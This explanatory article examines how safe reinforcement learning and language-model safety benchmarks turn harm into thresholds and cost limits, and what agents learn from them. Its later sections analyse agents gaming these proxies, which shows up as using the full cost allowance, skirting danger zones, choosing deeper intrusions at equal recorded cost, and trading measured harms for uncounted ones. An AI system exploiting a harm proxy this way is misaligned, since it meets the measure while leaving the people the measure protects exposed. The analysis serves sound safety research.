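# Threshold-based measures of harm in AI safety benchmarks, and what AI systems learn from them

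## What is a harm threshold, and where do AI benchmarks use one?

A harm threshold is a cutoff on a measured quantity that determines whether an act, a state or a whole system counts as harmful or safe. Researchers use AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests, to compare how safely different systems behave. These benchmarks contain many thresholds because most harm comes in degrees, but a test has to produce a number or a verdict. Researchers often train systems against the same measures, so where a threshold is set affects what a system learns as well as how it scores.

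The simplest example is Safety Gym, a suite of test tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal on a floor dotted with danger zones. The zones are flat circles that have no physical effect on the robot, but the program adds a cost when the robot drives over one. Under the default settings in *engine.py*, the file that builds these environments, the cost of any single time step is either 1 or 0. A robot that clips the rim of a zone for five steps therefore gets a total cost of 5, the same as a robot that drives to the centre and stops there for five steps. The total reflects how long the robot was inside, but not how deep it went or whether the five steps were consecutive.

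### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, and an algorithm makes the ones that worked well more likely. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. After every step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. In *Goal*, a task in Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, a robot has to reach a goal. Its reward for each step is proportional to how much closer it has come to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. An episode is one run from start to finish, here 1,000 steps. Cost is a separate number that records unsafe behaviour.

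OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) uses the example of a self-driving car to explain why harm should be measured separately from reward. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the best policy. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets it.

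The standard model of this arrangement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) In its simplest form, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the problem is to find the policy π that will

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, T is the number of steps in an episode, E is the average over many episodes under the policy π, and d is the maximum total cost allowed. Versions differ in detail. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster robot benchmark, defines the totals with a discount, so that later steps weigh less, but reports undiscounted totals as estimates.

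The E in the second line means that the limit applies to the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth has an average cost of 25, which satisfies a limit of 25. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains, for chemical plants, that the formula gives a statistical guarantee but does not rule out individual violations. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that this is weaker than a rule that must hold at every time step. It also differs from a cap on the probability of ever leaving the safe region.

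### Three different lines

People use the word "threshold" for at least three things in this field, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An event threshold is the point at which a single act or state starts to count as harmful. For the robot, it is the rim of the circle. For a reactor under automatic control, it might be a maximum temperature, with a high penalty above it and little or none below. Language models have event thresholds too, but these are described in words and a judge has to apply them. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions in a software environment. Each task comes with a rubric describing actions that would be unsafe in that setting, and a second model judges whether the agent took one.

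A cost limit, the d in the formula, is the total cost that an agent may run up, usually on average per episode. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot that keeps to the limit may still be doing something unsafe 2.5% of the time. They call the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning that the experimenter chooses it. *BARC-Bench* has a much stricter counterpart for language models, in which one unsafe action makes the whole attempt unsafe, even if the agent later finishes the task properly or defers. This amounts to a cost limit of zero, applied to each attempt rather than to an average.

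*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that researchers typically set d for each task according to its difficulty, so that comparisons between methods stay informative. They do not normally work out how much harm is tolerable. When the paper's experiments used a limit of 20 for every task, every method's returns fell to near zero on two of them, and the methods could not be told apart. Adjusting d by task is a sensible way to keep a test useful, but it makes d a poor guide to safety in absolute terms.

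A pass mark is the score at which a judge or evaluator calls an answer or a whole system safe. Tomilin and colleagues call a trained policy safe when its cost per episode stays below 25, which is also the cost limit they use in training. Under one ranking rule that Ray and colleagues propose, every agent that exceeds the limit is strictly worse than every agent that stays within it. With a limit of 25, an agent with an average cost of 26 ranks below one with 24, no matter how much better it does the task.

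For language models, the threshold is usually a score on a judge's rating scale. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five benchmarks that pose harmful requests to language models. In one of them, HEx-PHI, a judge model rates the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. To make the five benchmarks comparable, Khan and Hadfield-Menell counted a rating of 4 or 5 as unsafe and anything lower as not unsafe, so an answer rated 3 counted the same as one rated 1.

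### What the lines measure

None of these thresholds measures harm directly. Each uses a harm proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. Time inside a painted circle, for example, is a proxy for the injury or damage a real robot might cause. A proxy covers only what its designer included. The first constrained level of the goal task contains eight danger zones and one fragile vase, but the vase does not count toward the cost, so a robot can knock it over without penalty.

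The gap is wider with language models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell write that an evaluator cannot observe harmfulness in an output, and often has no objective label to check a judgment against. Evaluators infer it from signs such as compliance with a malicious request, usable detail or a breach of policy. These signs differ across the benchmarks Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied. A response counts as harmful under HarmEval if it raises an ethical concern, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details, which is a much higher threshold.

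A benchmark can fail because its proxy measures the wrong thing, or because the proxy measures the right thing but loses most of its information when a threshold reduces it to yes or no. Replacing the yes-or-no score with a finer one fixes only the second problem.

The threshold matters most for graded harm, which varies with how far, how long or how strongly something happens. Examples are the robot's depth in the zone and the difference between an answer that describes in general terms how a fraud works and one that supplies a working script. Context-dependent harm is different because the same act can be harmful in one situation and harmless in another. An agent that deletes a folder of old files does nothing wrong if the owner asked for it and backups exist, but if either condition is missing, the deletion is a serious failure. A finer scale for deletions would not help, because the command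 is the same in each case and only the circumstances differ.

Benchmark designers have begun to build context into the judgment. The judge in *BARC-Bench* has to weigh each action against the permissions, evidence and consequences that the rubric sets out. On 300 attempts that three people also reviewed, the judge matched the majority view 90% of the time, while pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time on average. Other designers add a middle category. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judge models sort users' queries into safe, unsafe and dual-use, meaning that the request could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The judgment on the model's response, however, is still either safe or unsafe.

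Some evidence suggests that fixed thresholds work least well when harm depends on context. In an exploratory analysis of 13 models, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked the models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. One plausible reason is that it is fairly easy to tell from the text of an answer whether it assists a fraud, but much harder to tell whether it wrongs the person it mentions.

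### Three shapes of harm

How much information a yes-or-no measure of harm loses depends on how harm grows with exposure. Toxicologists plot this as a dose-response curve, with dose along the bottom and harm up the side. Three curve shapes are enough to explain most of the argument.

The curve may have a true threshold, staying at zero up to some dose and rising only after that. A limit set at exactly that dose classifies every case below it correctly, but still treats all the cases above it as equal. If the designer misjudges the dose, some harmless exposures will be classed as harmful, or some harmful ones as harmless. A fixed limit suits this shape best, and Ray and colleagues rely on something like it when they defend constraints. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the measured quantity does not make the system meaningfully safer.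 Yet they also recommend counting all costs during training, including those below the limit, arguing that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk, which fits a different curve.

The other curve is a straight line through zero, where harm is proportional to dose and no dose is safe. Any threshold on it is arbitrary and ignores the accumulation of small harms. If the threshold is a dose of 10, a hundred people who each receive a dose of 9 suffer 900 units of harm in total, but the measure returns zero, while one person who receives 11 counts as a harmful event.

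On a steep curve, harm grows faster than the dose. If harm rises with the square of the dose, a dose of 110 does a hundred times the harm of a dose of 11, but a yes-or-no measure with its threshold at 10 records one event in each case. The measure misses comparatively little at low doses, where harm is slight, but it misses nearly all of the disastrous harm at high doses.

Some robot benchmarks already charge costs along curves like these. Tomilin and colleagues use a yes-or-no cost for several tasks, but in a task where a walking robot must stay under a low ceiling, the cost is zero up to the permitted height and then climbs with every further bit of height. In others it grows with depth inside a danger zone, either in a straight line or as a square, so that a foot grazing the edge costs less than a foot landing in the middle. With the weights set to 1, their formulas for a round zone give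 these costs per step:

| Position | Yes-or-no cost | Straight-line cost | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside the rim (90% of the radius from the centre) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Halfway between centre and rim | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| At the centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The graded versions score a graze differently from a direct hit, but a robot that passes just outside the zone still gets no penalty under any of the three. Grading the penalty this way therefore restores the differences above the event threshold but does not measure harm below it.

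### An older attempt at the same problem

Fixed numerical limits on graded harms are much older than AI. An occupational exposure limit is a maximum concentration of a substance in workplace air, averaged over a stated time. The most widely accepted ones come from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists. According to *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, they mark conditions that "nearly all workers" can meet day after day without ill effects, though the Conference accepts that a small percentage may suffer discomfort or even illness at or below the limit. The limits rest on the premise that every chemical has some concentration that does no injury, however often exposure recurs. That premise may be false for ionizing radiation and some carcinogens, and in the early 1980s regulators proposed some limits that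 left a risk no greater than that of familiar workplace dangers such as falls and electrocution. Exposure limits are a useful comparison for AI benchmarks because the people who set them had to choose one number for a harm that rises by degrees, often without knowing how the harm varied with exposure. They also left a long record of revisions, and the Conference's committee issued its 1946 list on the understanding that it would be "subject to annual revision".

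## How do safe reinforcement learning benchmarks turn harm into a number?

Safety Gym set the pattern for robot benchmarks in this field. Designing it meant deciding which events count as unsafe, what number to assign each one, how to combine the numbers and how large a total is acceptable. Later suites have revised some of these decisions, but CRAX, released in June 2026, still uses much of the same scoring method.

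### What Safety Gym counts

A robot in Safety Gym can incur cost in five ways: entering a flat danger zone called a hazard, touching or moving a vase (a small block that represents a fragile object), touching a rigid pillar, pressing the wrong button in tasks where it has to press a highlighted one, or bumping into a fast-moving object called a gremlin. Ray and colleagues distinguish the five by the control problem each poses, rather than by how serious the accident would be. A hazard offers no resistance, a vase slides when pushed, a pillar stays put, a wrong button can look like a goal, and a gremlin keeps moving.

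The suite combines three robots (a simple one that slides and turns, a two-wheel-drive car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) with three tasks at three levels of difficulty. The lowest level, for debugging, contains no dangers, which leaves 18 environments with constraints. The layout changes at random with every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

At each step, the program outputs a separate cost for each kind of danger that counts in that environment, along with an overall cost. The overall cost can be the sum of the separate costs or an indicator cost, which is 1 if anything unsafe happened during the step and 0 otherwise. Every benchmark task uses the indicator cost. A robot that hits a gremlin while standing in a danger zone gets a 1, and so does a robot that brushes against a vase. The indicator cost therefore doesn't record how severe the harm was, what went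 wrong, or how many things went wrong at once.

Level 1, the first constrained level, leaves some objects out of the cost. In the goal task, the robot can hit a vase without adding to its cost, and in the pushing task it can do the same with a pillar. Vases and pillars count toward the cost only from level 2. This gives researchers an easier level to start with, but it also means that a robot can break a vase at level 1 and still finish with a cost of zero.

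### The case for a limit

Ray and colleagues defend this design by pointing to problems with the usual way of specifying safety, a fixed penalty for each unsafe act, like the collision penalty in the self-driving car example. The designer cannot calculate in advance which size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and can only find out by training the robot. The robot learns to behave unsafely if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. Even a penalty that produces the right behaviour by the end of training does not keep the robot safe while it is learning. This mattered to Ray and colleagues because they expected more training to move out of simulators and into the real world.

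A cost limit avoids the guesswork about penalties because it is stated in terms of behaviour. A limit of 25 means no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode on average, and anyone can check whether the trained robot meets it.

The same argument supports the yes-or-no cost. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends these indicator costs because they make constraints easier to specify. The average of a yes-or-no cost is a frequency, and people can judge how often an event should be allowed to happen. It is much harder to say whether 25 units of depth-weighted intrusion into a danger zone is too many. But an indicator cost leaves out severity, so it is a reasonable choice only if the events are roughly equal in harm.

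Their second argument is that safety rules should be separate from task goals, because a single score for both lets a robot make up for an accident by working faster. Ray and colleagues also reject the definition of a safe agent as one that can always return to any state it has left. They write that this is sometimes a good rule of thumb in robotics, but that it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

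The third argument is the "saturation point" mentioned earlier. Ray and colleagues use it to explain why they prefer constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues several scores at once and none has a built-in stopping point. If a safety requirement has a saturation point, a designer needs a way to specify it, and the cost limit provides one.

This premise is the justification for treating an agent with a cost of 5 as no safer than one with a cost of 24. It is plausible for some quantities. For example, a bridge that can bear many times its heaviest load gains little from more strength. The premise is much less plausible for time spent inside a danger zone, because nothing suggests that the first 25 steps are harmless. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally saturate, but they do not try to show that safety saturates at a cost of 25 in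 any of their own tasks.

To compare agents over a whole training run, they use the cost rate, which is the total cost since the start of training divided by the total number of steps. They prefer it to measures that count only the cost above the limit because they assume that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. They admit that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady run, although the steady one is clearly preferable.

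The other premise is the ranking rule described earlier, which puts every agent over the limit below every agent within it. Among agents within the limit, one ranks above another if it has a higher return (the total reward in an episode) or a lower cost rate, and does at least as well on the other measure. A lower cost rate therefore still counts in an agent's favor below the limit, but only if its return is at least as high.

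These two premises are in tension. If equal sums of cost mean equal risk, then going from 24 to 26 is no worse than going from 4 to 6, yet the ranking rule treats the first change as decisive and the second as minor. The rule is easier to defend as a convention for comparing algorithms, which is roughly how Ray and colleagues introduce it, noting that different situations call for different rules. It is of little use for predicting which robot a person would prefer to be near.

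### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues answer at length the objection that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make systems act as their users intend, starts from the observation that people are bad at writing down what they want. A reward function that looks correct can produce unsafe behaviour because the designer left something out. A constraint needs a cost function, which the designer can also get wrong.

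They reply that constraints are compatible with the methods alignment researchers prefer, because techniques for learning a reward function from human judgments can learn a cost function just as well. They also conjecture that dividing the specification into things to do and things not to do makes it easier to learn, because the algorithm has fewer possibilities to search. They expect the prohibitions to carry over between tasks. A reward function for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

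The reply shows that constraints need not make the specification problem worse, and transfer is a real advantage. But the paper's experiments test neither conjecture, and all of them use costs that the designers wrote by hand. VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* quotes a critic named Cook, who points out that a self-driving car told to avoid collisions could still drive two centimetres from other cars at all times. A designer could add a rule about distance, and then another for whatever the car does next, but can't be sure the list is complete without knowing in advance what solution the system will find. OpenAI answered that Safety Gym was only one of many safety projects.

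Researchers have since taken up the suggestion of learning the costs. In *TraCeS*, Low and Kumar (2025) argue that cost functions and cost limits are often unknown or hard to specify, because someone would have to anticipate every unsafe behaviour. Their method learns a safety model from a small number of labels and estimates how each decision affected safety. This reduces the work of writing rules, but the labellers still have to decide what counts as safe.

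### The baseline results

Ray and colleagues trained several algorithms on all 18 constrained environments as baselines for later research. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard method that here ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for cost, and the size of the penalty rises and falls during training until the agent meets the limit. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) solves a small optimisation problem at each update to keep the agent within the limit throughout training. Achiam, one of Safety Gym's designers, introduced CPO with other colleagues in 2017.

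They report each result relative to PPO, which scores 1 on every measure. The violation score needs some explanation. If C is an agent's average cost per episode at the end of training, then

violation = max(0, C − 25) / (C of PPO − 25)

If PPO ends with a cost of 75, an agent with a cost of 50 has a violation of 0.5, and an agent with a cost of 26 has a violation of 0.02. Agents with costs of 25 and 5 both have a violation of zero. The averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each, were as follows.

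| Measure | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1 | 0.24 | 0.784 |
| Violation at the end of training | 1 | 0.026 | 0.593 |
| Cost rate over all of training | 1 | 0.245 | 0.646 |

Ray and colleagues concluded that the tasks involve a real conflict between reward and safety, since the algorithms that ignored cost earned high returns by doing unsafe things. The Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more or less reliably, but CPO exceeded it in virtually every environment, which contradicted the 2017 results. They attributed this to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO. They also warned that they had tuned the algorithms by hand and that the figures did not show the best each could do.

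The table supports those conclusions, but how safe PPO-Lagrangian looks depends heavily on the measure. Its violation score is 97% lower than PPO's, while its cost rate is only about 75% lower. Part of the gap arises because the cost rate includes early training, when the agent had not yet learned the limit. The rest arises because the violation score excludes the first 25 units of cost in every episode.

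PPO-Lagrangian's safety also meant losing about three quarters of PPO's return, and with the four-legged robot its average return was 0.0. Plain PPO could make that robot walk and complete its tasks, so the robot's body was not the obstacle. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms struggle to learn safe walking. CPO kept more than half of PPO's return with the same robot, but its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's. The ranking rule places a robot that stays within the limit but achieves nothing above one that does useful work but exceeds the limit. That order may well be right for a surgical robot, but it is harder to justify for a robot that occasionally rolls over a painted circle.

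### What later suites kept and changed

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on newer physics software and added robots, multi-agent tasks and more realistic camera views. They kept the hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins, and set the cost limit at 25 for every algorithm they tested.

Their main addition for measuring harm was a set of speed limits. In these tasks a simulated animal or humanoid earns more reward the faster it runs, and the cost is

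c = 1 if v > v_limit, and 0 otherwise

where v is the robot's speed. (The main text describes the cost loosely as the speed itself, but the formal definition in the appendix is this yes-or-no one.) Speed is a natural candidate for a graded cost. A robot moving at twice the limit has four times the kinetic energy of one moving at the limit, and would do correspondingly more damage in a collision, but it pays exactly the same as a robot that is 1% over.

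Constraints do have a clear effect in these tasks. An ant-shaped robot trained with PPO had an average cost of about 944 per episode, so it was speeding nearly all the time. PPO-Lagrangian reduced this to about 5. Ji and colleagues report that, over the speed tasks as a group, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%.

Their scoring also relies more heavily on the limit than Safety Gym's ranking rule did. Their tables treat a lower cost as better only when the cost is above the limit, and they mark as optimal the algorithm with the highest reward among those that comply. For the ant-shaped robot, a method called CUP earned a reward of 3,297 with a cost of 23.56, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,222 with a cost of 5.43. CUP is marked optimal for earning 2% more reward, despite more than four times as much speeding. Safety Gym's ranking rule would have compared the two on reward and on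 cost rate over the whole of training, so PPO-Lagrangian would not have lost to CUP if it also had the lower cost rate. The tables do list the final costs, but a reader who checks only which algorithm is marked optimal will miss the difference.

HASARD (2025) moved the tasks into the first-person game Doom, where the agent has to act on what it sees on the screen. It offers soft constraints, which allow an agent some cost as long as the average stays within a limit, and hard constraints, which allow no violations. Hard constraints suit dangers for which a tolerable average is the wrong standard.

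CRAX, by HASARD's lead developer Tomilin and colleagues, grades some costs by degree, but most of its five types of constraint are yes-or-no. The constraints cover hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries.

| What the agent does | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|
| Touches a solid obstacle | Yes or no |
| Enters a round danger zone | Grows with depth |
| Enters a square danger zone | Yes or no |
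| Exceeds a speed limit | Yes or no by default |
| Rises above a ceiling | Grows with the excess height |
| Puts a restricted foot on the ground | Yes or no |
| Leaves the permitted area | Yes or no |

CRAX also adds up the costs of several hazards, where Safety Gym would have recorded a single 1. This is more informative, but it is hard to find a theory of harm behind the choice of formula for each hazard. The hardest level of the goal task contains both round and square zones. A robot that grazes the edge of a round zone incurs almost no cost, while a robot that grazes a square one incurs the full cost. The zone's shape determines the formula, although there is no reason to think that a square danger is more all-or-nothing than a round one. CRAX also includes a formula for speed in which the cost grows with how far the robot exceeds the limit, but the yes-or-no version is the default.

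Some effects add no cost. In the pushing task, only the robot can incur cost, so the block it pushes can pass through a danger zone without penalty. If the block stood for a trolley and the zone for a group of people, that would be a serious omission.

Tomilin and colleagues still scored agents against the limit, and in one respect they extended the practice. Their main table counts how often each algorithm earned the highest reward while keeping its cost below 25. To judge safety during training, they use cumulative violation, which adds up only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues had argued against this kind of measure in 2019. It does reveal violations that don't show up in final scores. In the humanoid speed task, every constrained algorithm they compared finished within the limit, but all except one had exceeded it during training. However, the measure cannot distinguish an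 agent that stayed just under 25 throughout training from one that never did anything unsafe. The cost of a single step has therefore become more sensitive to severity, but the assessment of a whole agent depends on a fixed limit at least as much as it did before.

### Who sets the limits, and why

In OpenAI's example of the self-driving car, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate before training begins. Safety Gym's environments supply the costs, and Ray and colleagues likewise say that the system's human designer should choose the limit. In a benchmark, however, the designer is a researcher comparing algorithms, and the robot puts nobody at risk, so there is no one to ask what accident rate would be acceptable.

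Ray and colleagues used a threshold of 25 for every robot, task and level, and gave no reason for the number. Ji and colleagues also used it, and Tomilin and colleagues made it their default. The number now means different things in different benchmarks, although sharing it makes their results look comparable. In Safety Gym, 25 means 25 steps on which something unsafe happened. In a round CRAX zone with the weight set to 1, a robot reaches the same total after 25 steps at the centre or 250 steps just inside the rim. In the task with the low ceiling, 25 corresponds to no particular number of steps, because the amount each step adds depends on the robot's height and on a scaling constant.

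The event thresholds have more explicit justifications, but these seldom concern safety. Tomilin and colleagues set each speed limit relative to the speed an unconstrained robot of the same build reaches. At the easiest level, the ant-shaped robot may move at up to 2.62 metres per second, the humanoid at 1.41 and a one-legged hopper at 0.74. The hardest level halves these limits. A faster robot therefore gets a higher limit, whereas a limit based on collision damage would depend on the robot's mass and what it might hit. In one set of tasks by Ji and colleagues, a pair of robotic hands throws and catches a ball, and a cost is incurred when certain finger joints leave the middle half of their normal range. The paper does not connect this threshold to any injury or mechanical failure.

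These choices are meant mainly to keep the tests useful. Tomilin and colleagues say that a benchmark should be neither immediately solvable nor so hard that progress is impossible, and they make each level harder by adding hazards, lowering the ceiling or tightening the speed limit. They recognise that real applications differ in how much error they can tolerate, since perfect safety may be unattainable in road traffic but nuclear reactor control allows no error. Their software lets users change the cost limit to suit the application.

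A cost limit can be too high even for testing algorithms. In two of the eight CRAX tasks at the easiest level, the ceiling task and one where a robot must avoid stepping in danger zones along a path, PPO finished below the limit of 25 even though it ignores cost, so the limit had no effect. In one of these tasks, PPO also had the highest reward of all the algorithms, so it appears in the table as the best safe performer.

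## What does an agent learn from a yes-or-no cost and a fixed limit?

Plain PPO stayed below the limit in two CRAX tasks, but in most tasks pursuing reward takes the agent over it. The training algorithm then has to bring the cost back down, and how it does so affects which harms the agent learns to avoid. Much of this effect follows from the formula alone.

### Turning the limit into a price

PPO-Lagrangian and similar algorithms replace the constrained problem with a single score. If R is a policy's average return per episode, C its average cost and d the cost limit, the score is

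L = R − λ(C − d)

This is the Lagrangian, and λ (lambda) is the Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. For a given λ, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest L. Because λd is the same for every policy, this is equivalent to maximising R − λC, the return minus a penalty of λ for each unit of cost, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do.

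The algorithm also has to find the right price. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning software, gives the usual rule. After each round of changes to the policy, the algorithm sets

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η (eta) is a step size. The price rises when cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose λ starts at 1, η is 0.035 and the limit is 25. A policy with an average cost of 45 raises the price by 0.7, while one with an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.35. After three updates in a row at a cost of 15, the price is zero, and the agent trains as if cost did not exist until it exceeds the limit again.

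### Why the best policy spends the whole allowance

At the solution, the price and the cost satisfy

λ(C − d) = 0

Mathematicians call this condition complementary slackness. If the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on cost) is zero, the policy that earns the most reward already complies with the limit, as PPO did in the two CRAX tasks. Otherwise, the best policy incurs exactly as much cost as the limit allows.

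*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that any two policies can be combined into a third whose average return and cost are a weighted average of theirs, for example by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between them. Suppose a careful policy earns 12 at a cost of 10, and a reckless one earns 20 at a cost of 60. A mixture of 70% careful and 30% reckless earns 14.4 at a cost of exactly 25, so under a limit of 25 it beats the careful policy. The same argument rules out every policy that costs less than 25 as the best one, as long as some policy over the limit earns more.

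Once an agent meets the limit, it gets no reward for reducing its cost further. If two policies both meet the limit, one with a cost of 5 and a return of 14.3 ranks below one with a cost of 25 and a return of 14.4. This ranking matches what a designer wants only if the limit is set at the saturation point that Ray and colleagues describe.

The formula doesn't reward the agent for reducing cost further once it is below the limit. The update rule also lowers the penalty weight whenever cost is below the limit, which weakens the incentive to be careful. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, analyse training as a control engineer would analyse a thermostat, and call the limit "a setpoint which the system should maintain".

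In experiments, an agent's cost can follow the limit closely. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO-Lagrangian agents on four of Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, where cost is the number of steps on which the robot was speeding. They used cost limits of 25 and 400, with ten training runs for each.

| Robot | Cost, limit 25 | Cost, limit 400 | Return, limit 25 | Return, limit 400 |
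|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 24.5 | 357.8 | 1,683 | 1,683 |
| Walker | 22.6 | 381.7 | 3,128 | 3,400 |
| Half-cheetah | 22.3 | 315.4 | 2,746 | 2,940 |
| Ant | 27.8 | 323.5 | 3,387 | 2,727 |

Under the looser limit, every robot sped at least 11 times as often, with little or no gain in return. The hopper's speeding rose almost fifteenfold while its return stayed the same. In the other three tasks, the change in return was smaller than the standard deviation between runs at the looser limit. Loosening the limit can't reduce the best achievable return, so the ant's lower average return reflects imperfect training. These agents used most of the cost they were allowed even when doing so didn't increase their return.

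This does not happen in every experiment. In Ji and colleagues' results for the ant-shaped robot, PPO-Lagrangian used only about a fifth of its allowance.

### Two routes with the same cost

The allowance matters more when units of cost represent different amounts of harm. Suppose the true harm at each step is the square of the robot's depth in a danger zone, with a depth of 0 at the rim and 1 at the centre. The robot can take either of two routes to its goal.

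| | Shallow route | Deep route |
|---|---|---|
| Steps inside the zone | 25 | 25 |
| Depth at each step | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Recorded cost | 25 | 25 |
| True harm | 25 × 0.1² = 0.25 | 25 × 0.9² = 20.25 |
| Return | 20.0 | 20.1 |

The deep route does 81 times as much harm as the shallow one, but its Lagrangian is higher by 0.1. This gap is the same for any λ, because λ multiplies the same cost on both routes. Raising λ or tightening the limit may keep the robot out of the zone altogether, but neither can make the shallow route score better than the deep one.

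The cost is somewhat more informative in a real circular zone, because a deeper crossing is usually longer. A straight path that reaches a depth of 0.9 spends about 2.3 times as much distance inside the circle as one that reaches 0.1, so at a steady speed its total cost is about 2.3 times as high. The robot can reduce that cost by going faster, which would probably make a real accident worse.

To change the robot's choice, the designer would have to record the true harm as the cost and also lower the limit, for example to 10. If the limit stayed at 25, the two routes would cost 0.25 and 20.25, both still under it. The penalty on cost would then fall to zero, and the robot would take the deep route as before.

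### What an average permits

Because the limit applies to the average, an agent can also learn to concentrate its cost in a few episodes. Suppose one policy spends 25 steps in a danger zone in every episode, while another spends all 1,000 steps there in one episode out of 40 and never enters it in the rest. Both average 25 steps per episode, so if the second earns slightly more reward, it is the better solution to the constrained problem, despite its rare disastrous episodes.

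*Saute RL* (2022) reports the cost of episodes during training in a task where a simulated car has to reach a goal, and its figures show how much an average can leave out. In the table, TRPO is an algorithm closely related to PPO, and PID-Lagrangian is a version of the Lagrangian method with a different rule for updating the penalty weight.

| Algorithm | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
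|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID-Lagrangian looks safer than TRPO-Lagrangian on average, but its 99th percentile is considerably worse, so a designer who cared mainly about rare, serious failures would choose TRPO-Lagrangian. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) require constraints to hold within each episode, which would rule out a policy that occasionally fails disastrously. Other constraints limit the worst cases directly.

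### What the cost leaves out

A robot has a cost of zero whether it is one centimetre or one metre outside a danger zone. If the shortest path runs along the zone's edge, the best policy takes that path, like the self-driving car that stays two centimetres from other traffic.

Safety Gym's single constraint penalises all harms equally, so an agent can also trade one kind for another. If bumping into a gremlin for one step saves two steps in a danger zone, the algorithm favours the bump, regardless of which is worse in reality. The cost also gives a robot already in a danger zone no incentive to avoid a vase. The general form of the Lagrangian allows a separate limit and penalty for each kind of harm, which would stop trades between kinds, but the designer would have to justify several limits instead of one.

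Harms that carry no cost do not enter the calculation, and a constraint on other harms can make them more likely. Suppose the direct route to a goal crosses a danger zone, while a detour knocks over a vase that doesn't count towards the cost, as in level 1 of Safety Gym's goal task. As the penalty for entering the zone rises, the detour becomes the better route. The recorded cost falls, but partly because the agent has replaced a harm the benchmark measures with one it doesn't.

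### What depends on noise, the algorithm and the state

The results so far follow from the formula, but an agent's behavior near the rim also depends on how it moves and what it can observe. If its movements are imprecise, a path along the rim will sometimes cross it, and each crossing counts toward the limit. The best policy then keeps only as much distance as the limit requires. A robot could follow the rim for a whole episode with a 2.5% chance of being inside at each step and still average a total cost of 25.

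A yes-or-no cost also gives no warning on the step before a crossing. Algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian partly make up for this with a cost critic, a second network trained to predict future cost from the current state. If the robot's sensors show how far away the danger zones are, the critic can learn that being close to one tends to lead to cost, but it has to learn this from crossings. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods without a model of the environment or a store of past experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

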